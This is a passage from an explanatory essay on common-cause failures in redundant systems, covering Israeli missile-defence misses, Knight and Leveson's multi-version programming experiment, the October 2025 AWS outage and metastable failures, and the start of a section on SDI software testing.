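Nuclear engineers faced the same question about backup pumps and emergency generators. Karl Fleming, then at the American reactor company General Atomic, proposed a simple answer in *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems* (1975), which engineers now call the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the probability that one component fails. The model assigns a fraction β of those failures to shared causes, which disable all the components together, and treats the rest as independent. The probability that all *k* components fail is then approximately

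$$P_k \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^k.$$

In the interceptor example, *Q* is 21.6% and the shared part is 2%, so β is 0.02 / 0.216, or about 9%. The formula gives 5.8% for two shots and 2.1% for four, very close to the exact values. Engineers commonly use a β between about 1% and 10%. With enough backups, the second term becomes negligible and only βQ remains, so the only way to improve the system further is to reduce the shared causes.

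Testing components one at a time cannot reveal β, because a lone failure looks the same whatever caused it. Engineers have to record how often several components fail together. Such events are rare, so the nuclear industry pools records from many plants. Outsiders cannot estimate β for David's Sling, since Israel does not publish how many interceptors it fires at each target or how many of them miss.

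The first operational use of David's Sling, in July 2018, shows what such a record would contain. One interceptor exploded in flight and the other came down in Syria. Israel Hayom (2018) reported that investigators found a technical failure and also that the crew had not activated the system correctly. A wrong activation can spoil both shots, and if it did here, the second interceptor provided little backup.

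The model is crude in two ways that matter for air defence. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component, although a real one might disable only two interceptors out of four. Later versions add parameters for this. The model also treats β, the share of failures that come from shared causes, as constant. That share may well rise at peak demand, as on Gettysburg, where operational pressure was behind several problems at once. A β estimated from calm conditions would then put the floor too low.

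### When sirens and interceptors fail together

An attack twelve days before the strikes on Dimona and Arad produced much stronger evidence of a common cause. On 9 March 2026 Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon, fired several missiles at central Israel. One hit Ramle and another hit a satellite station in the Elah Valley, wounding 16 people in all. The military had tried to shoot both down, and air defences intercepted the rest. Fabian reported at the time that no sirens sounded in either area.

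Sirens and interceptors are meant to back each other up, because people who have reached a shelter are much safer if the interceptor misses. Suppose, generously, that interceptions fail 8% of the time and sirens 5%, all independently. Both fail for a given missile with probability 0.4%, and for two given missiles with probability

$$(0.08 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.000016,$$

or one in 62,500. The rates are only illustrative, but no reasonable ones would make independence believable here.

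The most likely explanation is a late or wrong track, which is the computer's estimate of a missile's path. The computer uses the track both to guide interceptors and to decide which towns to warn, so a bad track harms both. The radars must have detected the missiles at some point, because crews fired interceptors at them. The military called the event an "isolated failure" against a familiar threat and said it had made adjustments to improve interception in the north, but it did not say what had gone wrong.

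A strike on Haifa in June 2025 had a clearer cause. An Iranian missile landed in a public square without any siren or interceptor launch. Investigators traced this to a "pinpoint technical failure" in detecting the warhead, according to a Times of Israel report archived by Airwars. No layer of the defence can intercept a missile that goes undetected, so more Arrow interceptors would not have changed the result.

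Warnings gave residents of Dimona and Arad several minutes to reach shelter, so the radars probably detected the missiles in time. The failure probably came later, in the choice of interceptor, the guidance data or the interceptors themselves. The two misses could still have a common cause. The warnings also meant that shelters could protect people when interception failed. Nearly all of Dimona's residents used shelters, according to Israel National News, and the strike there wounded fewer people than the one in Arad, where most of the injured had been outside the shelters.

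### The findings eight months later

By late November 2026 the military appeared to have published no final findings. Fabian's article of 20 November still attributed the missed interceptions only to separate and unrelated errors.

Auditors may have found weaknesses before the war. State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman visited both towns the day after the strikes and said he had given the prime minister, the defence minister and the military chief a classified report on air defence before the fighting began. He urged them to act on it (State Comptroller of Israel, *Following Operation Rising Lion, we submitted a highly confidential report*, 2026). His office's published reports for December 2025 include a short notice of an air defence audit, *Audit of Aerial Defense in the Defense Establishment*, but the office withheld the audit's contents. It is not known whether either document discussed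 using David's Sling against Iranian missiles. If one did, the missed interceptions would resemble the Patriot's IFF problem of 2003, which exercises had exposed before the Iraq war.

In November the air force's chief air defence investigator told Bloomberg anonymously that Israel had extended the range of David's Sling and could now withstand weeks of sustained attacks (NDTV, *Hit By Iran War, Israel Pivots To Cheaper Air Defence*). The upgrade shows that the system had room to improve against long-range missiles, but not whether the improvements addressed the errors of 21 March.

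Specialists analysed every missile fired at Israel, whether or not a crew intercepted it, and kept updating the software, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026), which summarised an article in the newspaper Maariv. Some changes took only days. This is a great improvement on the Gulf War, when American Patriots ran without recorders and a correction reached Dhahran a day late. But frequent changes make past results harder to use, because the software that hit a missile in the first week of the war may differ from the version that missed one in the fourth. Each update can also introduce a new fault, as a more accurate clock conversion apparently did in the Patriot.

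## An experiment with 27 versions of one interceptor program

Firing more interceptors of one type stops helping once shared faults cause most of the misses. Running more copies of one program helps even less, because every copy has the same faults and fails on the same inputs. In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed making the copies different, a method known as multi-version or N-version programming. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The computer then runs all the versions on each input and acts on the majority answer.

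Suppose three versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs, so *p* = 0.001. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.000003,$$

or three in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for one version.

Supporters also expected large savings. Avizienis suggested that versions that had not gone through the usual checks might together cost less than one carefully tested program and be more reliable. He and his former student John Kelly even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and look only at the disagreements, so nobody would have to work out the right answers. By the mid-1980s, Airbus had two separately written programs controlling the slats and flaps of its A310. The Swedish railways had two controlling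 signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

All of this depended on different programmers making different mistakes. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had accepted any output that both programs agreed on, so they could easily have missed a shared error. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption directly in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

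### The task and the tests

Knight and Leveson chose a small piece of an imaginary missile defence system, based on a problem from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points are too far apart to fit inside a circle of a given radius. Other inputs specify which conditions matter and how to combine them. The program then decides whether to allow an interceptor to launch.

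Twenty-seven students each wrote a version of the program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They were graduate students or final-year undergraduates, and most had only a few months' work experience. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed, so an unclear specification was unlikely to cause shared mistakes.

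Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program was tested on a different set of inputs, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The test was realistic for software of this kind but could not reliably detect rare failures. A program that fails on 0.07% of inputs, the average in this experiment, has an 87% chance of passing (0.9993²⁰⁰).

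Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already gone through several million test cases in the earlier experiment, supplied the correct answers. Each program produced 241 values per input, most of them intermediate results, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any value was wrong. They estimated that a million such inputs corresponded to about 20 years of use, assuming the radar detected something unusual every ten minutes.

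### Ten times too many joint failures

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The expected numbers in this table follow from the failure counts of the 27 programs, on the assumption that failures were independent:

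| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 551 | about 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | about 0.5 |
| Total | 1,255 | about 127 |

The total is ten times what it would be if the programs failed independently, and the second row is even further off. With independent failures, a million inputs would probably include no case of three or more programs failing together. There were 704, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

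To rule out chance, Knight and Leveson compared the excess with the random variation one would expect in such a count. With *n* inputs, a probability *P* of a joint failure on each, and *K* observed joint failures, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}} \approx \frac{1255 - 127}{\sqrt{127}} \approx 100.$$

Their exact value was 100.51. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

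Some pairs of programs provided almost no backup for each other. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. The two programmers worked about 3,000 miles apart, so copying is an unlikely explanation. If both programs gave the same wrong answers, an engineer who tested them by comparing their outputs would have missed all 323 failures.

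### What the programmers got wrong

The programs contained 45 faults. Some were ordinary slips, such as writing *i* instead of *j*, which made one program fail 1,297 times. But about half involved two or more programs, and these tended to be subtler.

The specification called for comparing two angles, but four programmers compared their cosines instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the experiment's comparison function used only six significant digits, and the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees. Angles of 179.98 and 179.99 degrees are distinct at six digits, but their cosines both round to −1.00000. This fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

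Another fault concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in opposite directions, at an angle of 180 degrees, or in the same direction, at an angle of zero. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures, because some inputs are special cases that are difficult to handle in several parts of the solution. For example, three points in a line are awkward for a programmer who calculates an angle and may also be awkward for one who calculates an area. An inspector looking for identical faults would not connect the two errors.

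### Why hard inputs cause shared failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had published a mathematical explanation six months before Knight and Leveson first presented their results. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they imagined a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of their programs that would fail on it, which measures how hard the input is.

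Pick two programmers at random who never communicate. On a given input, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, which is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is what independence predicts, since E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program. The second term is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real task. Otherwise, averaged over many pairs, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

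An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose no program ever fails on 99% of inputs, which are easy, but each program has a 10% chance of failing on any one of the remaining hard inputs.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| One program fails | 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two programs both fail | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three fail | 0 | 2.8% | 0.028% |

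Each program still fails on one input in 1,000, as in the calculation that made voting look attractive, but the vote now goes wrong on 280 inputs in a million instead of three. The only change is that the failures are concentrated in 1% of the inputs. The programmers did not copy from each other, and no two were especially likely to make the same mistake. But when one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the next program has a 10% chance of failing instead of 0.1%.

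The independence formula is correct within the hard inputs, where a 10% failure rate for each program gives a 2.8% failure rate for three voting programs. The mistake is to apply the formula to the average rate of 0.1%, which is low because most inputs are easy. Peak demand may consist largely of hard inputs. If every input in an attack were hard, the three voting programs would fail on 2.8% of them, nearly 10,000 times the three in a million that the designer expected.

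An earlier experiment by Kelly is consistent with this. He ran 18 programs on 100 inputs, which Knight and Leveson thought might have been chosen to check difficult cases. Single programs failed on 27% of the inputs on average, and groups of three voting programs still failed on 20%.

Voting can even do harm. If an input defeats 60% of programmers, a majority of three programs fails on it with probability

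$$3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 + 0.6^3 \approx 65\%,$$

and adding more versions pushes this towards 100%. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases might be rare. Even with a milder distribution, which they made up for illustration and in which no input defeated more than 10% of programmers, they needed 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, where independence predicted that five would do. The beta-factor model simply assumes a fixed share of common causes, while Eckhardt and Lee's model derives the joint failures from differences in difficulty.

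### Making the versions different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all programmers come from one population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. A project manager can require one team to use a different programming language, algorithm or testing method from another, which may change what each team finds hard. If the difficulty is θ_A under one method and θ_B under the other, the probability that both programs fail is

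$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee's model had ruled this out because it has a variance in place of the covariance, and a variance can't be negative.

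The 1% of inputs that are hard in the example can be divided into two halves. Suppose method A fails on 15% of the first half and 5% of the second, and method B does the reverse. Each method still fails on 0.1% of all inputs, but both fail together on 0.0075% instead of 0.01%, a reduction of a quarter. If the rates were 20% and zero instead of 15% and 5%, the two programs would never fail together.

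It is difficult to know in advance which methods have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field, saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment in which researchers planted errors. A different method may also be a worse one, so that its extra failures cancel the benefit. Littlewood and colleagues noted that mixing methods can even make a system of three voting programs less reliable. The safest conclusion from Littlewood and Miller's model is that two different, equally good methods should beat one method used twice when either program alone can save the system, though this does not give the size of the gain.

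### The critics and the reply of 1990

Most of the criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment came from Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed no proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the task was too small for the programs to vary much. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

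They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200-case test, which was only an entry check. Experience did not seem to prevent shared failures. One Irvine participant had programmed professionally for more than ten years, yet his program's failures correlated with those of a program written by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

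The critics' best evidence was a later UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote flight control software. Its organisers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson replied that independence concerns failures on the same input, for which the organisers had published no figures. Different faults can also make programs fail together, so a count of identical faults doesn't show whether the programs fail independently. After acceptance, the UCLA group found 11 more faults, including another identical pair. The numbers are small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

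Joseph's better objection was to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed if most of its versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. A voter would detect that such versions disagreed and could raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson replied that a program which produces no answer has failed too. Which side is right depends on the system. A railway can turn its signals red and wait, so for the Gothenburg programs a detected disagreement is far less serious than an agreed mistake. A missile defence has no safe way to wait. Its final output is also a choice between launching and not launching, so any two programs that get it wrong must give the same wrong answer. However, many of the counted failures were errors in intermediate values that may not have changed the launch decision, so the experiment probably overstates how often the final answer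 was wrong.

The task was indeed small, at a few hundred lines of code per program. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. They noted that the UCLA flight control program was also small, and that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left its teams less room to write different programs.

Another experiment, led by NASA with four universities, made the result more convincing. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that programmers wrote 20 versions from one specification and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, the study used a development method close to that of the UCLA flight control experiment, and its results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail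 independently.

### How much voting gained

Rejecting independence does not make voting useless. Knight and Leveson also calculated how often groups of three of their versions would have failed:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | about 700 |
| Three versions voting, on average | about 40 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | about 1 |

The last figure follows from the failure counts of the 27 versions. Voting made the system about 17 times as reliable as a single version, but the factor would have been more than 600 if the versions had failed independently. In the NASA study, the average failure rate fell from 0.6% to 0.02%, a factor of about 30.

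These are averages, but a real project gets only one group of versions. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three did considerably worse than some single versions. A team with one of the six versions that never failed would have gained nothing from voting, although it could not have identified that version from 200 tests.

Engineers have to measure the gain for a particular system by running the combined system under a realistic operational profile, because they can't calculate it from the failure rates of its parts. Knight and Leveson could precisely measure joint failures because they had a million inputs and a trusted program to check the answers, but few projects have either.

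Cost also limited the method for a long time, since writing three versions cost roughly three times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. However, AI models can also make the same errors as one another.

Aircraft makers had already drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, who help each other find mistakes in the requirements. Any mistake left in the requirements would have been in every version, so a vote among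 the versions could not have corrected it.

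## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. Prime video streaming and Amazon Music failed, and the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025).

The outage started in a system that AWS had protected by running three copies of one program. Two of the copies failed by interfering with each other, whereas Knight and Leveson's programs failed together because the same inputs were hard for several of them. Engineers repaired the damage in under three hours, but the outage continued for almost 12 more, largely because the repair released a rush of delayed work that other automated systems could not get through. Part of this later phase was a metastable failure, an overload that feedback keeps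 going after its original trigger has gone.

### An empty address record

Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Software finds the database through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The addresses change often as machines go in and out of service, so AWS automated the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes the two programs involved. The Planner regularly produces a new plan of addresses, and the Enactor writes the plan into the DNS records. AWS ran three Enactors in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

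Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. Because the slow Enactor did not repeat its earlier check, it then overwrote the database's main record with its old plan. The second Enactor was just starting its clean-up, which deletes plans many versions out of date. It deleted the old plan that had just come into force, which removed every address from the record.

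From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, software could not make new connections to the database. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

Programmers call this kind of latent fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The check and the clean-up were both sensible. A slow Enactor caused harm only if another one finished a much newer plan at exactly the wrong moment, so a test with all three running at normal speed would have passed every time.

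### The collapse of the lease manager

AWS rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. A manager program holds a lease on each physical machine and renews the lease by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks depend on the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually expired during its failure. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

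When the database returned, the manager tried to renew the expired leases. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse".

A program can work at full speed and achieve nothing, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the manager can complete 10 leases a second, divides its time equally among all waiting machines, and abandons any attempt after 5 minutes. With 600 machines waiting, each lease takes a minute, but with 12,000 each would take 20 minutes, so every attempt times out and starts again. If engineers let in 1,000 machines at a time, each batch finishes in 100 seconds.

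AWS's engineers eventually did something similar. They had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease. This account is AWS's own, but its admission that it had no procedure makes it more credible.

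New virtual servers then waited for their network settings because the system that distributes those settings also had a backlog. The delay lasted until 10:36 a.m. AWS does not describe a feedback loop in this system, so this may have been an ordinary backlog rather than a second metastable failure.

### Health checks that removed working capacity

The late network settings also disrupted the health checks for AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers. A separate system runs these checks and removes from service any component that fails. During the outage, this system brought new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. Because the next check often succeeded, the system kept removing the same components and putting them back.

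All this switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, which triggered an automatic failover that withdrew capacity from whole locations. Customers got connection errors when the remaining capacity could not carry their traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover. The healthy equipment came back into service and the errors stopped.

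*Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, a set of university slides, uses the term "killer health check" for a check that removes an overloaded server and so overloads the others. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share a load of 850. If the checks wrongly remove two, the other eight must handle about 106 each. They slow down and fail their own checks, which then remove them too.

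Removing a server is the right response when it has broken and the others have room, but not when the fault is in the checks. Borrill (2026) points out in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* that silence alone does not distinguish a delay from a breakdown. But many checks failing at the same moment is evidence of a common cause, because independent breakdowns rarely coincide. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in a failover, though this will also leave more broken equipment in service.

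Another safeguard did not cover the failure that occurred. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as intended, but a system holding account data then sent it invalid responses, which locked customers out. The site's designers had arranged for it to bypass that system if requests failed, but had not allowed for invalid responses.

### How a retry storm keeps itself going

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) brought failures like the lease manager's under one framework. The standard example is a retry storm. The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* explains it with a database that can handle 300 queries a second. A web application sends the database 280 queries a second and repeats any that get no answer within one second. A network fault then delays all queries for ten seconds.

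When the network recovers, about 2,800 delayed queries arrive at once, more than nine seconds of work for the database. New queries join the back of this queue and wait longer than a second, so the application sends each one again, doubling the load to 560 queries a second. The database can handle only 300, so the queue grows by 260 every second, and most of the database's answers are for queries that have already timed out.

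The network fault is the trigger, which causes the first overload. Long waits then cause repeats, which make the waits longer. Repairing the network doesn't stop this feedback loop, because the network is already working. Without repeats, the database would have cleared the backlog in 140 seconds with its spare capacity of 20 queries a second.

The database was in a vulnerable state before anything went wrong. It could handle its load indefinitely, but a trigger could push it into an overload from which it would not recover. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, worked out where this state begins. Let *C* be the system's normal capacity and *w* the largest factor by which feedback can multiply its load. If feedback does not also reduce the capacity, the system always recovers when its normal load *L* satisfies

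$$L < \frac{C}{w}.$$

If the application sends each query at most twice, the limit is 300 / 2 = 150 queries a second. Below 150, the database can clear its queue even if the application repeats every query. Between 150 and 300, repeated queries can keep the queue from clearing, so returning to the usual 280 is not enough to end a storm once it has started.

### Why a test at normal peak load misses the problem

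At 280 queries a second, the database can be healthy or stuck, depending on what happened earlier. An ordinary load test starts with an empty queue, so the database stays healthy and the test passes. A test that raised the load slowly to 299 queries a second would also pass. To find the problem, testers have to overload the system briefly, return it to normal load and see whether it recovers.

Even then the result can depend on small details. Huang and colleagues ran a small database on three servers, with a client that repeated requests up to four times, and cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds:

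| Processing power removed | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, repeated requests raised the load to about 20,000 requests a second, and successful requests fell by about 90%. The exact boundary would differ in another system, but a tester who happened to choose 9 seconds would have concluded that this system recovers from an 80% loss.

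A 2021 failure at Microsoft shows the effect of testing in calm conditions. Engineers released faulty software on the Friday before a long holiday weekend, when traffic was low. The fault used extra processing power, which did no visible harm until customers returned and overwhelmed the system.

At Twitter, a load test triggered a failure. Engineers were testing a well-established service at peak load on a busy day when its queues of requests grew. The longer queues filled the memory, so the software spent more time clearing memory and less time handling requests, which made the queues longer still. The engineers reduced the load in stages, eventually to its level before the test, but the success rate recovered only after a restart. The feedback reduced the service's capacity and did not depend on repeated requests.

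AWS tested its systems at large scale before October 2025. It is now adding tests of how the lease manager recovers, which suggests that the earlier tests did not cover a mass renewal of leases. Fault injection, which causes failures on purpose, can create such conditions. But Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues argue in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that testing cannot find this weakness unless engineers first narrow down the huge number of possible settings. Several of them work at AWS, and they define a metastable failure as "a self-sustaining congestive collapse", which is very close to the company's description of the lease manager.

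### The record up to 2022

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. The one at Twitter brought the total to 22, across 11 organisations. These failures included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors and latent faults triggered about 45%, and surges in load triggered about 35%. Many failures had more than one trigger. They most commonly lasted between 4 and 10 hours.

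These numbers come from failures serious enough for a public report, so they are weak evidence of how often milder ones occur. Many reports were also vague, and the researchers marked several cases as only plausibly metastable.

Repairs sometimes made the next failure worse. In 2014, servers in an AWS database called SimpleDB overloaded a central service with repeated requests, then stopped retrying and no longer worked. AWS's engineers blamed the failure on the servers no longer retrying and decided that they should continue. Endless retries strengthen the feedback loop, and about a year later a similar failure hit DynamoDB, whose servers kept repeating their requests. After a failure at Spotify, engineers added detailed logging to find out what had happened. During the next failure, every failed request took more work to process because of the logging.

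### Predicting the failure from a model

Later work tried to predict these failures without causing them. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models a server that can handle an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. In a simulation, the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5, but the queue was still full ten minutes later.

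Their mathematical model tracks the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. For each combination of the two, it gives the probability of moving to each neighbouring combination. Both numbers tend to fall when the queue is short and to rise once it passes a critical length of between about 65 and 100 requests. That range makes sense because the server takes 9 seconds to process 90 requests, and clients give up after 9 seconds.

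The model also shows how far arrivals must fall for a system to recover. When the researchers cut arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second, the queue emptied quickly. Three retries can multiply the load by four, so the worst-case formula guarantees recovery only below 10 / 4 = 2.5 requests a second. An engineer who relied on the formula would turn away about three quarters of the requests, when turning away 16% was enough. The formula gives a safe limit, but a model fitted to the particular system is a better guide during an outage.

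A load test can take a day or more to set up and run, while this analysis can show the danger zones in milliseconds. It is less precise, though. The researchers had to adjust the model to fit simulations, and it covers only retry storms.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, criticised earlier work for treating every metastable failure as an overload. They looked for the cause in components that disturb one another while each corrects its own problems. For example, a client repeats a request to get its answer, and the server, trying to clear its queue, spends time on the repeat even though it may have already answered the original. At a large gaming company, this kind of interaction made the number of active servers repeatedly rise and fall. That incident comes from a private report, so outsiders cannot check it, but AWS's health checks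 behaved similarly at first, repeatedly removing and restoring healthy equipment.

### Remedies and their costs

Limiting retries raises the load at which a system is safe. In the example with 300 queries a second, the safe load is 100 if the application may retry a query twice and 150 if it may retry once. Allowing no retries removes the loop, but every brief network fault reaches the user. Limits alone may not be enough, since the simulated server got stuck with only three retries. Clients can also wait longer after each failed attempt, but this delays requests that would soon have succeeded. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to let the server handle original requests before retries, which avoids the extra delay but requires the server to distinguish between the two.

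Refusing work early, known as load shedding, keeps the queue short enough for accepted requests to succeed. If the simulated server refused new requests whenever 50 were waiting, accepted ones would wait about 5 seconds on average, well within the 9-second limit. Load shedding still harms whoever gets refused. AWS reduced this harm in one service by delaying background jobs to prioritise requests that needed an immediate response. It also plans to improve its limits on incoming work by basing them on queue length.

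Spare capacity is the simplest protection. One database cluster that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered from a large surge without help. But most operators choose the vulnerable state because it is much cheaper. A database that handles 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. The operator would need ten times the database capacity to survive losing the cache. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and otherwise expensive.

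Restarting a stuck system clears its queues, but letting all the work back in at once can overload it again. AWS therefore removed its limits on new virtual servers gradually, from 11:23 a.m. to 1:50 p.m., although launches had been working normally since 10:36 a.m. During those hours, some customers may have waited for capacity AWS could already have supplied.

### How far the comparison with missile defence goes

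Brooker (2021) objected that Bronson and colleagues had overstated the novelty of their idea, because engineers in control systems and operations research already knew of such failures. Some of the pattern applies to missile defence. Targets compete for a limited number of channels, and a second shot at a missed target uses capacity just as a repeated request does. The invented battery from the first section can carry out 16 engagements a minute. If its crew fires again after each miss, a 10% miss rate reduces the number of targets it can handle in that time from 16 to about 14, and a 40% miss rate reduces it to about 10. False targets also add work, as when Patriots fired at Scud debris.

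AWS's health checks took working equipment out of service because of confusing data, and protective automation can do the same in a missile defence. When one radar contact became two, HMS Broadsword's computer stopped pointing Sea Wolf at either jet, although the missiles still worked. AWS's engineers had time to diagnose their problem and switched off the failover almost three hours after detecting it, whereas Broadsword's crew had less than a minute.

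The comparison with missile defence fails once a target gets through. Failed requests are retried, which prolongs the overload, but a missile that has landed needs no further engagement. A battery's queue therefore empties soon after the last missile arrives, and its overload cannot continue for hours as the lease manager's did. But the damage is permanent, whereas AWS could process much of its delayed work later. Load shedding in a missile defence means choosing which missiles to let through. Restarting is also much riskier during an attack. A Patriot in 1991 took 60 to 90 seconds to restart, long enough for a missile to pass through its range.

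## The dispute over Strategic Defense Initiative software and the limits of testing

In the 1980s there was a long dispute over whether anyone could trust the software in a defence against a large nuclear attack before an attack came. After an outage, a cloud company can find the fault, repair it and add a test for it, but this kind of defence would probably be used only once.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied how to shoot down ballistic missiles with weapons in orbit and on the ground. Software would have to track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, joined a panel advising the programme on computing. He resigned in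 June 1985, having made up his mind after the panel's first meeting, according to The New York Times (1985).

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the eight essays he had submitted with his resignation, Parnas (1985) argued that designers could not know what the targets would look like and that nobody could test the system at full scale. He argued that large programs became reliable only after people had used and repaired them, and the battle would be over before anyone could repair this one. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This conclusion is about what anyone could know beforehand, so it allows that the system might have worked.

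His opponents on the Eastport group, the panel he had left, agreed that a program of this size would contain errors. They disagreed with him about whether engineers could keep the errors from being fatal and show that they had done so.

### Targets that designers cannot describe

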